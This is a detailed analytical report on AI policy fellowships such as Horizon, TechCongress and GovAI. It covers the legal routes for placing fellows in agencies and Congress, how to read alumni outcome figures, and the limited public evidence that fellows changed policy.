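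Regular fellows' pay rose by 24% between late 2023 and the 2027 cohort, against 11% for junior fellows. The rates for the AI Rapid Response Fellowship are harder to reconcile with Zwetsloot's reasoning. Horizon created that programme for people who can work on AI security in the executive branch from their first day. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists US citizenship among the requirements and an existing security clearance as an advantage. Horizon also encourages applications from people who have worked in government. If its aim is to supply expertise within months, it may matter less whether these fellows stay. But an office used to a specialist paid $200,000 may find it hard to replace them at its own rates.

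Horizon also helps people who do not want a placement or cannot get one. Its Career Accelerator, launched in 2025, offers part-time remote training, mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people seeking jobs in AI policy. The first two cohorts had more than 60 participants, and Horizon committed about $400,000 in grants, an average of less than $7,000 per participant.

### The law on fellows in federal agencies

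Federal agencies need specific legal authority to take in someone paid by a private organisation, because federal law generally forbids officials to accept voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) gives fellows a legal route into government. Congress passed it to increase partnerships between the federal government and state and local governments, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024). The act also covers universities, federally funded research centres and certain nonprofits. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, a nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management.

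The agency that wants the worker decides whether the nonprofit qualifies. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* requires the nonprofit to send the agency its founding documents, proof of its tax status and evidence of what it does. If the agency refuses, the nonprofit can ask the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, to reconsider. The worker, the agency and the nonprofit sign an agreement before the assignment begins. The assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more.

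The regulations also require the worker to have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the organisation that sends them. A professor on loan from a university can meet this rule more easily than a newcomer whom a nonprofit has recruited for a fellowship. Horizon starts paying a full-time salary only when the placement begins, and it did not explain in its 2027 call how it meets the 90-day rule or whether its host agencies rely on another legal authority. The IPA is the best-known legal route from a nonprofit into an agency, but some fellows may enter another way.

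Congress designed the act for lending staff. The worker stays employed by the organisation that sent them, and after four continuous years must go back to it for at least 12 months before starting another assignment. The agency or the sending organisation can end the assignment at any time, and should give 30 days' notice and its reasons where possible. The assignment ends automatically if the sending organisation no longer employs the worker.

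### The law on fellows in Congress

The text of the IPA does not support press accounts that describe it as the basis for fellowships in Congress as well. Its definition of a federal agency covers executive agencies, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the House, the Senate, or their members' offices or committees. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not much like the bodies already listed, and the regulations in force in June 2026 named no additions.

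Congressional fellowships depend on the rules of each chamber. House members may not accept private money to run their offices, and since 1977 the ban has also covered donated services. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) lists an exception for internships and fellowships that primarily benefit the participant's education and do not give special interests an undue advantage. An organisation outside the congressional office should run the programme and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose or approve their fellows, but they and their staff may not raise money for a programme that places people in their offices.

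A fellow costs a House committee almost nothing. Under the Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023, updated June 2026), fellows do not count towards the maximum number of employees a committee may have, and the committee cannot pay their travel or other expenses. A fellow may not carry a business card that suggests the House employs them.

The House exception is an awkward fit for technology fellowships. The Ethics Committee defines a fellow as someone in an established mid-career education programme who continues to receive their usual pay from a sponsoring employer. That describes a company scientist on secondment better than a programmer who has left a company to join TechCongress. The rule also treats the fellow as the main beneficiary, whereas the usual argument for funding these programmes is that they help Congress. Travis Moore, who worked as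 a House staffer for six years, told Roll Call that he founded TechCongress because he had needed such help himself. In practice the fellow and the office both benefit, and congressional offices have accepted TechCongress fellows for a decade.

Under the *United States Senate Manual*, a Senate office that wants an outsider's full-time services for more than 90 days in a year must get that person's written promise to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If someone other than the government pays a person who works there for more than four weeks, the person's supervisor must report who pays and how much at the start, every quarter and at the end. The House had no equivalent reporting rule when the watchdog group POGO compared the two chambers in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Both chambers restrict work that would benefit a fellow's sponsor.

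### From placement to job

None of these arrangements gives a fellow the right to stay. The host office has to find a vacancy and money for the salary, or the fellow has to look elsewhere. Horizon helps with the search, and reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles.

By the end of a placement, hiring managers can judge a fellow on work they have seen, and the fellow knows which offices are likely to have openings. Placements can lead to jobs in fields far from AI, too. POGO recorded that Benjamin Reinke, a nuclear specialist whom the American Nuclear Society paid to work with the Senate energy committee in 2016, later joined the committee's staff. So did Brie Van Cleve, a fellow from a national laboratory who worked for a senator on the same bill. Other fellows take what they have learned to another part of government, as Houed did when she moved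 to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy.

The last step, from fellow to staff member, can mean a pay cut. A fellow earning $130,000 may have to accept less from a House office, possibly for the same work. Zwetsloot wanted to avoid this problem by keeping fellowship salaries modest.

### Other designs

Horizon's model combines recruitment, training and placement. Others do only part of this, or do it for different people.

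| Programme | Who it takes | Where they work | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Technology specialists, including newcomers to policy | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | Host office |
| TechCongress | Technologists | Congress | Host office |
| Federation of American Scientists | Scientists | Federal agencies | Host office |
| GovAI research fellowship | Newcomers and people changing field | GovAI's own programme | The fellow, with expert guidance |
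| Conservative AI Policy Fellowship | Mid-career government staff | Their existing offices | Their existing employer |
| Talos | People seeking careers in European policy | Mainly think tanks | Host office |

TechCongress is the programme most like Horizon, but it concentrates on Congress. Moore copied the idea from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, which has long brought medical professionals to work in Congress for a year. TechCongress has placed 140 people, and 16 more began in January 2026 in offices of both parties. Fellows do not always end up where they expected. One fellow, Houed, hoped to work on consumer protection but went to the office of the Speaker of the House, where she contributed to a report on competition in digital markets and worked on a bill to expand broadband.

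The Federation of American Scientists' tours of service are a narrower route into federal agencies, and they are connected to Horizon, which has given the federation money.

GovAI's three-month fellowships come earlier in the pipeline. Fellows choose their own research project and are guided by an expert. The Washington version, GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, focuses on contact with both parties and how the American political system shapes AI policy. It is open to early-career applicants and to experienced professionals from neighbouring fields. For Ruth, it could supply the published work and contacts that would strengthen a later application to Horizon. A GovAI fellow does not join a government office, so the programme needs no special legal authority and no host willing to take a beginner, but the fellow also misses what Houed learned by working inside one.

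The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains people who already work in government. This avoids the risk Zwetsloot described, since nobody has to hire an unproven newcomer, and he often found this approach easier at CSET. The drawback is that a part-time course will not give a legislative aide the knowledge of someone who has spent years building AI systems.

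In Europe, Talos follows the sequence most like Horizon's, with a part-time course on European Union policy and then paid placements. Britain's technology ministry runs its own fellowships without a private sponsor.

### What the sponsor controls

In a placement fellowship, the sponsor decides who enters the pool, what expertise they have and how many places there are, while the host office chooses from that pool and sets the daily work. A donor to Horizon could therefore do much more to get officials working on AI security than to get a particular clause into a bill. Horizon also says it refuses money from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes. The Rapid Response Fellowship supplies people to work on AI security at salaries most agencies would struggle to offer, and the agencies remain free to direct them.

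Fellows also have some control, because they choose which offices to approach. If most of a cohort prefers committees that deal with China or national security, those committees will gain staff even if neither Horizon nor its donors intended it. TechCongress chooses the branch of government for its fellows by sending them only to Congress.

Under the IPA, a sponsoring nonprofit can also end an assignment or let a person's employment lapse. This would be a clumsy way to influence an agency, which would lose a worker and have good reason to ask why. The prospect of a second term is a more ordinary source of pressure, since a fellow who wants one has a reason to stay on good terms with both the sponsor and the host.

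Control is less clearly divided at think tanks, where the same donor may fund both the host's research and the fellow's salary, as happened at CSET in 2022. Horizon sends all its junior fellows to think tanks, so the least experienced fellows may work where a donor has the most ways to influence what they study. The donor's influence depends on the think tank, since the Foundation for American Innovation and the Carnegie Endowment have their own funders and interests.

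GovAI selects its research fellows and arranges their guidance. Fellows choose their own topics, but no outside office tells them which questions it needs answered. GovAI's funders can therefore have more effect on what fellows study than Horizon's funders can have on what a Senate aide does, though officials are free to ignore the resulting paper.

The Foundation for American Innovation chooses which staff to admit, what to teach them and whom they meet. The government hires them, pays their salaries and directs their work. Because they already draft bills and brief the members, they can use what they learn without waiting to be hired.

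## Where do alumni go, and what do the figures prove?

The best-known AI policy fellowships report that most of their alumni take a next job in policy or close to it. These figures are much weaker evidence that the fellowships caused those careers, because the programmes choose people who already want to work in policy and rarely publish what happened to rejected applicants.

### TechCongress

Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, told Roll Call in early 2026 that two-thirds of its graduates had moved into public service and nonprofit organisations. *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026) puts the number placed at nearly 140, including a class of 15 that started only in January. The two-thirds therefore applies to between 120 and 140 people, so 80 to 95 of them would have moved into such work.

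"Public service and nonprofit" is a wide category. In a 2025 post, TechCongress described the same two-thirds as working in the "public sector and social impact spaces", which could include charities that have nothing to do with lawmaking. TechCongress also counts 35 congressional staff among 130 fellows. Together, these figures suggest that about a quarter of fellows join congressional staff and another two-fifths go to agencies or nonprofits.

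Victoria Houed's career shows how much the figures depend on the definition of success. After her job at the Commerce Department, she spent 2025 helping to start the Recoding America Fund, a nonprofit that aims to make government more effective. TechCongress can count her as a success throughout, but a count of government employees would have excluded her in 2025.

### Horizon

Horizon's best-known figure is that 100% of the fellows who had finished their fellowships stayed in policy. It appears in a Founders Pledge recommendation that describes Antony Blinken as secretary of state, so it probably dates from before he left office in January 2025. Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows at the time, but Founders Pledge does not say how many had finished. Every fellow Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, though Founders Pledge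 thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

In its 2025 call for applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon said that more than 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time policy and government roles, and that 100% had moved into such roles or graduate programmes. Horizon said it had "dozens" of alumni, so a few people's decisions could change either figure by several percentage points. The call for the 2027 cohort, as published by Binghamton University, keeps the 90% figure and omits the 100% one.

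Neither figure is a retention rate in the usual sense, because Horizon reports that alumni moved into these roles after the fellowship but gives no later date at which it checked whether they were still there. Someone who took a think tank job for six months and then joined an AI company could count towards the 90%. Horizon also does not define "policy", so readers cannot tell whether a job on a company's policy team qualifies.

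Horizon also publishes larger totals that include people who were never fellows. In its review of 2025, it says its programmes together helped more than 150 people move into emerging technology policy over three years. Longterm Wiki recorded this figure in its database as "Fellows Placed: 150", and an AI model that checked the entry marked it as confirmed with 95% confidence. A Horizon job advertisement from January 2026 shows why the entry is wrong.

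| Group | People | What Horizon gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows placed since 2022 | More than 80 | A full-time paid placement |
| 2026 fellows | 35 | Training, with placements to follow |
| Career Accelerator participants | More than 60 | Part-time remote training and mentoring, with grants for some |
| People helped through events, advising and headhunting | More than 1,000 | Anything from a workshop to an introduction to an employer |

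If about 80 of the 150 were fellows, the other 70 or so came from more than 1,000 people who had used Horizon's lighter services. That would be a success rate of around 7%, against over 90% for fellows. The lower rate would not mean the services had failed, since many people attend a workshop only to find out whether policy interests them. But the 90% rate applies only to fellows, not to all 150, and the two groups can't be added together because some people attend a workshop first and become fellows later.

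The Career Accelerator complicates the count further. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), it is open to professors who want to do policy projects alongside their research and to experienced policy professionals who want to specialise in AI. A tax policy expert's switch to AI is useful, but it doesn't increase the number of people working in policy.

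### Research fellowships

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that about 60% of alumni had settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ended. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including AI safety work outside governance. The report does not give the number of alumni behind the percentage, but they must mostly have finished before 2025, when the programme was smaller, because the 2025 fellows had not been out for a year. The report gives the number of 2025 fellows as 81 in one place and 74 in another. The higher number was a 125% increase on the year before, which implies about 36 fellows in 2024.

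GovAI's 60% and Horizon's 90% do not show that Horizon is the better programme. GovAI leaves out temporary jobs and students, and checks after a year. Its fellows have spent only three months on a research project, whereas regular Horizon fellows have worked in a policy job for at least a year before looking for their next one. GovAI is more generous in one respect, because it mentions alumni at Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those who went on to influential roles in AI governance, and a count limited to public service would exclude them.

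ERA, a research fellowship on AI risk that began in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 fellows. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of them with their employers but gives no overall rate. Claire Dennis, one of the 27, was a 2023 fellow, then a research scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA and GovAI can both fairly count her as a success, so adding up the successes of different programmes counts some people twice.

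*Where do AI safety fellows go*, an independent analysis, covered more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including GovAI, ERA and Talos. Most of those still working in AI safety were at nonprofits. About 11% of the full sample had gone on to another fellowship, which keeps them in the field but is not yet a career. The author relied on LinkedIn profiles, which covered perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who still worked in AI safety. People who have left the field have less reason to list the fellowship, so the sample probably overstates the share who stay.

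Surveys have the same weakness, and we can calculate how much it could matter for MATS, the mentorship programme, which mainly trains technical researchers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of MATS's first four programmes, answered a survey, and that 78% of them were working on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). That is about 56 of roughly 157 alumni. The true share would be 36% if none of the people who did not reply were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. It is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but narrowing the range would require information about those people.

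MATS (2026) also treats the results of a later survey with 123 replies as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to answer.

### After the first job

The share of alumni who stay depends heavily on when someone counts them. The U.S. Digital Corps places early-career technologists in federal agencies for two years. Its *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort* reports that 87% of its latest graduates were continuing in full-time government roles. Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) gives the class size as 71, so about 62 people stayed. This is a good result, but it describes graduation day and covers only government jobs.

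Sarah Schacht, a researcher who collected data while at Georgetown's Beek Center, studied 438 fellows from three older programmes that brought technologists into government. FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* reports that only 76 of them, or 17%, were still in government two jobs after their fellowship. The rate was 20% for the Presidential Innovation Fellows, 17% for Fuse Corps and 16% for Code for America. About a fifth of all the fellows became vendors to the government within two years.

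Schacht's figure is probably too low, because she relied on LinkedIn, public résumés and similar sources, and a surprising number of former fellows had left no trace online within a year. She also suggested reasons for the low figure that would apply less to Horizon. The older programmes advertised a "tour of duty", so some fellows may have treated them as a career break, while Horizon presents its fellowship as the start of a policy career. Others began looking for a government job too late, because they needed to start six to eight months before the fellowship ended. Horizon's help with the job search may prevent some of that. Even so, a programme that reports 90% at the first job could have a much lower figure five years later.

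The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government since 1973, long enough to measure whole careers. AAAS's *Program History* lists 4,645 alumni and a class of 281 for 2024–25. Its alumni site reports that 88% gained lasting professional connections, 84% translate scientific material to address complex problems and 76% continued to advocate for a specific policy. These figures give little indication of how many alumni work in government, and they have no comparison group.

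### What would have happened anyway

Even if all these counts were complete and accurate, they would not show how many alumni would have gone into policy without a fellowship. Ruth, the hypothetical student, already had a published paper and a mentor when she applied to Horizon, and might have found a think tank job on her own. Lars Erik Schönander was briefing congressional staff for a think tank before he joined TechCongress.

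Programmes also select for the outcome they later report. Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that, because Horizon wants fellows to move into public service permanently, it has to "select for people who are willing to work for public-sector salaries". Selecting this way is a sensible use of a donor's money, but it would raise the retention rate even if the fellowship had no effect on anyone. GovAI likewise looks for applicants with a serious interest in using their careers to help manage the transition to advanced AI.

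Khan, however, writes that many TechCongress fellows arrive without any government experience, and that technology policy is hard to enter without experience or connections. These fellows seem less likely than Schönander to have reached Congress without the program.

In a hypothetical programme, 90 of 100 fellows stay in policy. The programme also tracks 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place in the final round, and 70 of them enter policy anyway. It has therefore added 20 policy workers, though it could truthfully advertise that 90 of its fellows stayed in policy. At $131,000 per fellow, Horizon's full-year rate for 2026, pay and benefits total $13.1 million, or $655,000 per added worker. If only 40 of the unsuccessful applicants had entered policy, the programme would have added 50 workers at $262,000 each.

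| Fellows who stay, of 100 | Near-misses who reach policy anyway, of 100 | Workers added | Cost per added worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 10 | $1,310,000 |
| 90 | 70 | 20 | $655,000 |
| 90 | 60 | 30 | $437,000 |
| 90 | 40 | 50 | $262,000 |

The retention rate is 90% in every row, but the cost per added worker varies fivefold. A donor who knows only the retention rate cannot tell which row describes the programme.

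These figures exclude training and the sponsor's staff, and fellows' pay has since risen. At 2027 rates, a fellow costs $150,000 a year on the same basis, so the cost per added worker would be $750,000 and $300,000 in the two main cases. But the hosts get a year's work from all 100 fellows, including those who later leave or would have come anyway. The benefit also accumulates if people stay, so an added worker who cost $655,000 and remains for five years has cost $131,000 a year.

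Narrowly rejected applicants are an imperfect guide to what fellows would have done without the programme. If selectors can spot commitment, the fellows were already likelier to reach policy, and the comparison overstates the programme's effect. But some of those rejected enter policy through another fellowship. An applicant Horizon rejects and TechCongress accepts counts as having reached policy anyway, although both fellowships depend on private sponsors. The comparison therefore measures what one programme adds when the others exist, and may understate what they add together.

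A fellow who wins a permanent job may have beaten another capable candidate to it. In that case the office gains no extra staff, though perhaps more technical knowledge. In the MATS survey, alumni most often credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), but 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what a field can do, whereas a stronger résumé may only change who gets the job, unless it helps an employer find a better candidate.

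### A comparison of fellows and finalists

The best evidence on this question comes from fellowships outside AI. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compares fellows with finalists who did not become fellows at four American programmes: Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows. It covers 2,141 people in 17 cohorts, with job histories from Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles.

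They compared how each group's rate of government employment changed after people applied, a method called difference-in-differences. If fellows had always been somewhat more likely to work in government, the method would subtract that existing gap. The remaining difference is an estimate of the programme's effect, provided that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the fellowship.

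In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowships began. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to be employed, so the programmes seem to have changed where people worked. Finalists were more likely to work at universities, in professional services such as consulting and law, or at private companies.

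The study also found that 57% of the finalists who did not become fellows worked in government at some point in the following years. Retention rates therefore call for caution, because many people who miss out on a fellowship enter government another way. The 57% can't be subtracted from a retention rate, though, since it covers any government job at any time in those years.

The main doubt is why the finalists missed out. In some programmes, a "finalist" had received an offer of a kind but no placement. Roll Call's *Staffers Left Behind* (2014) describes this in the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which named about 600 finalists from 12,000 applicants. The finalists then had to find a full-time post themselves by a deadline, and many could not. If agencies hired the stronger or more persistent finalists, those people might also have done better without the programme. Difference-in-differences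 can't remove an advantage that first matters when people start looking for government jobs. The problem would be smaller if finalists missed out through bad luck, for example because their preferred agency had no vacancies that spring.

Applying the 30-point estimate to Horizon or TechCongress would be a guess. A fellowship might make more difference to an AI specialist than to a typical public policy graduate, because the specialist has well-paid alternatives. But Horizon also counts jobs at think tanks, which rejected applicants may get more easily because think tanks don't have the slow federal hiring process. If the estimate did carry over, each added worker would cost $437,000, as in the third row of the table.

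Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that access to government jobs seems to be a bigger obstacle than motivation, because applying is slow and confusing, while a fellowship offers one application and a clear timetable. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, governments could get some of the benefit of a fellowship by fixing their own hiring. The Trump administration has instead dismantled the Presidential Management Fellows Program.

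### Studies that could settle it

The most reliable design is a lottery among finalists. With a cohort of 35, Horizon could give 20 places to the candidates it was sure about and draw names for the other 15 from 30 finalists whom its staff rated about equally. Only chance would separate the 15 winners from the 15 losers, so any lasting difference in their careers would be due to the fellowship. Losers could apply again, as long as the researchers kept them in their original group for the analysis.

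A single year's lottery would include too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 90% and 70%, a study needs about 60 people in each group, which would take Horizon four years. Detecting a difference between 90% and 80% would take about 200 in each. Several programmes could reach these numbers sooner by running the same lottery and pooling the results. Staff who believe they can tell the candidates apart may be reluctant to leave a decision to chance, but a lottery limited to close cases would replace only the decisions they are least sure about.

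A programme that will not use a lottery can compare applicants just above and just below its admission cut-off, since the two groups are probably much alike. This works only if staff score everyone before deciding and then keep to the scores. MATS comes close at one stage. Of about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, the roughly 600 with the highest scores for research, technical and personal skills went through to the final stage. Comparing applicants on either side of that line would show the effect of reaching the final stage. But only about 120 people received offers, probably few of them from near the line, so most of those compared would not have done the fellowship. Horizon would find the method harder to use because it puts so much weight on attitude.

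Both designs require following everyone for years, including rejected applicants. Applicants could agree to this when they apply. Researchers would then check where people work after perhaps one, three, five and eight years, and record government, think tank and company jobs separately so that readers could apply their own definition of success. Linos and her colleagues showed that researchers can do this using public profiles, without a survey. Profiles miss some people, perhaps including those in sensitive security jobs, so researchers should report how many people they could not find and how much those people could change the result.

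GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of what alumni did after its programmes, and plans to use it to improve recruitment, selection and career support. Adding finalists who did not take part would allow a comparison like the one Linos and her colleagues made. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, more than 200 for each place, and already gives shortlisted candidates a work test and an interview.

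## Have alumni changed policy?

Over 90% of a programme's alumni could stay in policy without changing any laws or rules. Fellows have held posts close to important decisions on AI, and some have worked on particular measures. But in the best-known cases, the public evidence does not show that a measure would have turned out differently without them.

### Posts, work and outcomes

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical student, finishes her fellowships and joins the staff of a Senate committee, which then approves a bill on tracing advanced chips. The programme that trained her could claim that she worked for the committee, that she worked on the bill, or that the bill is different because of her.

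A staff directory would prove that Ruth had the job. To show that she worked on the bill, the programme would need something more specific, such as a draft with her edits or a colleague's account. To show that she changed it, someone would have to work out what the committee would have done without her. An earlier draft that lacked the tracing clause would help, especially if a colleague remembered that nobody had thought of the idea until she proposed it. Even then, another aide or a think tank might have suggested it a month later.

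Programmes may exaggerate a fellow's work to impress donors, and members of Congress may play it down to keep credit for their own policies. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had expected its fellows to help draft legislation. The offices that hosted Horizon fellows were more guarded. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that the senator decided his own policy and that his fellow always worked under senior aides. Senator Todd Young's office said that its biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". But an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its AI fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing. The committee later hired the fellow.

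Alumni who work under supervision can still influence policy. Senior aides also supervise permanent staff, yet those staff write first drafts that can settle many questions nobody later reopens.

### Export controls

Export controls limit what companies may sell abroad, and since 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The Washington Examiner found Horizon profiles of two fellows who had worked on them. One was at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export control bills, and Horizon described her as "supporting export controls". The other was a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls. He studied whether the controls could reduce risks at the intersection of AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

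The profiles are good evidence that the fellows held these posts and reasonable evidence of the subjects they covered. But the quoted descriptions do not mention a bill or rule that either fellow worked on, and "supporting" could mean anything from arguing for stricter controls to preparing papers for a hearing.

The committee's leadership also had strong views. In a report issued under its chairman, Michael McCaul, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) called the unimpeded transfer of American technology to China one of the largest causes of China's scientific rise. It accused the Chinese Communist Party of evading American controls for more than 20 years. The Examiner does not date the fellowship, so the fellow could have arrived before or after the report. McCaul probably did not need persuading that controls mattered, but he may have needed a fellow to explain which technologies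 to control.

The committee got such help from TechCongress as well as Horizon. TechCongress placed Zeena Nisar there to work on biotechnology, China and export controls. She had already moved from molecular biology into policy research, as she described in *Meet the June 2022 Fellows*. Without Horizon, the committee might have asked for another TechCongress fellow.

National security groups also argued for export controls. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, briefed congressional staff on the controls in April 2026. Its *Action Alert* (2026) then urged committee members to vote for 15 export control bills, which it called bipartisan. The group argued that American chips should not strengthen China's military, a concern that would apply even if advanced AI posed no risk of catastrophe. The bills came too late to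 explain what the Horizon fellow did, but they show that the committee had other allies pressing for the same policy.

The data scientist's work may have had a more specific result. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of some laboratory instruments that analyse cells and proteins. According to FDD (2025), these instruments produce data for training AI systems used in biological design, which is very close to the subject the fellow had studied. However, the Examiner does not connect him with the rule, and the agency may have assigned him the subject because it was already preparing the rule. Internal memos showing whether his research came before or after the decision to regulate would be much better evidence.

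### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill, which improved its chances of passing but did not make it law.

Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, before Banks introduced the bill, his office and that of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no reply. The public record therefore shows that the fellow worked in Banks's office around the time of the bill, but not that the fellow worked on it.

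The simplest rival explanation is that Banks wanted the bill anyway. Putting American buyers first is a natural position for a Republican worried about China, and Warren's part in the letters suggests the concern about Nvidia went beyond one office. A technical adviser might still have affected the details, such as which chips the bill covered or how a seller would prove that no American customer was waiting. Dated drafts showing who wrote each section would help settle this.

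Horizon's placements in Congress, nine Republican and six Democratic, do not show a clear preference for either party. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 60% of the time. The party split is weak evidence, though, on whether the programme favours a particular policy. Export controls, for example, have support in both parties, so a fellow could advance them while working for either one.

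### An antitrust report and a research programme

The evidence about Victoria Houed, the TechCongress fellow in the Speaker's office, is more specific, because Roll Call named an antitrust report on digital markets that she worked on. The subject and date fit the report that the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee published in October 2020.

If that was the report, Houed cannot have prompted the investigation, because the subcommittee opened it in June 2019, before her year in Congress. Many other people, including the subcommittee's own staff, worked on the findings. She may have improved the technical passages or strengthened a recommendation, but only a comparison of drafts could show that. The report could change the law only if Congress passed bills to carry out its recommendations.

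Lars Erik Schönander worked on renewing the small-business research programme, but the Senate committee would have had to consider the renewal even without him. Any influence he had would be in how the proposals differed from the ones his colleagues would have written.

### RAND and AI licensing

Jason Matheny, chief executive of the think tank RAND, made the boldest claim of influence. He told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which he expected the White House to announce the following week. President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of that month.

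RAND has hosted Horizon fellows, but Matheny was describing the work of the whole organisation, so his remark does not show that any fellow contributed. "Informed" is also vague. It could mean that officials copied a threshold from a RAND paper, or that they read the paper and did what they had already planned. Matheny was speaking to his own staff, whom he had reason to encourage. He had also overseen technology policy in the Biden White House before he joined RAND, so some officials there may already have known his views. His claim would be supported if a definition or number appeared in a RAND analysis before it appeared in the government's text, particularly if the officials who wrote the text confirmed where they got it.

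It can be hard to trace where a policy idea came from, as with a proposal to license AI developers. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed licensing plan to contacts in the Omidyar Network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow, and his spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was working on the plan.

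The senators had other possible sources for the idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly urged Congress to require licences, and so had a researcher at another think tank with Open Philanthropy funding. Not everyone linked to the same donor agreed. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The resemblance between Alstott's plan and the senators' framework is therefore weak evidence of where the senators got the idea.

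The evidence that Alstott affected one senator's thinking is more direct. After he and others testified about the dangers of AI in September 2023, Mitt Romney said that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney was clearly listening, but the word "underscored" suggests he was already frightened.

### Britain

Politico also reported in October 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. This claim is about who held the posts, and it does not show that British policy would have been different if other people had held them.

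The government may instead have chosen to study the risks of advanced AI before hiring alumni. Few people in 2023 had spent years studying these risks, and many of those who had came through GovAI or similar organisations. A minister who wanted an office to study them would probably have hired from that group even without sharing its outlook. The same doubt would apply to any GovAI alumnus in a British government AI body. The case that alumni changed policy would be stronger if they had advised ministers before the government made these risks a priority, and if early official papers showed other plans.

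### How much one staffer can matter

Studies of ordinary congressional staff give some idea of how much influence to expect from a fellow. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) uses House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow about 2,800 staffers who moved between members' offices. If one office produces fewer bills after a staffer leaves and another produces more after she arrives, the method attributes the change to her. It analyzes thousands of moves together, adjusting for the member and the other staff in each office.

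A study found that staff account for 37% of the difference in the number of bills between high-output and low-output offices by one method, and 49% by another. The share was only 20% to 25% for bills that got through committee or passed the House, where party leaders and committee staff have more say, and roughly 40% for bills that became law.

A team with up to 18 full-time people shares that influence very unevenly. In Kao and Ji's model, the average staffer adds 1.4 bills a quarter, compared with 14 for the average Representative, but the median staffer adds almost none. Under their fitted distribution, about one staffer in 18 adds at least one bill a quarter. Many of the others answer letters or run the office, so a fellow who works on legislation would have a better chance. Staff in most legislative jobs had three to four times the effect they would have had in other jobs. Even so, a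 programme that places 15 fellows in Congress should expect most of them to make little measurable difference and perhaps one or two to make a large one.

Staff affected an office's output in the quarter they arrived, which is encouraging for fellowships that last only a year. But Kao and Ji found no lasting effect on the number of bills after a staffer left. A fellow may help pass a law that lasts, but the office's output will probably return to its previous level unless it hires the fellow or a similar replacement.

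Staff influence also depends on the subject. Members accounted for about 70% of the differences between offices on the usual left-right scale, but staff accounted for 78% on a second scale, which covers less partisan disagreements. Political scientists find the second scale hard to interpret, and Kao and Ji did not study AI separately. If chip controls are among the less partisan issues, though, staff may be able to influence them more than they could tax or abortion policy.

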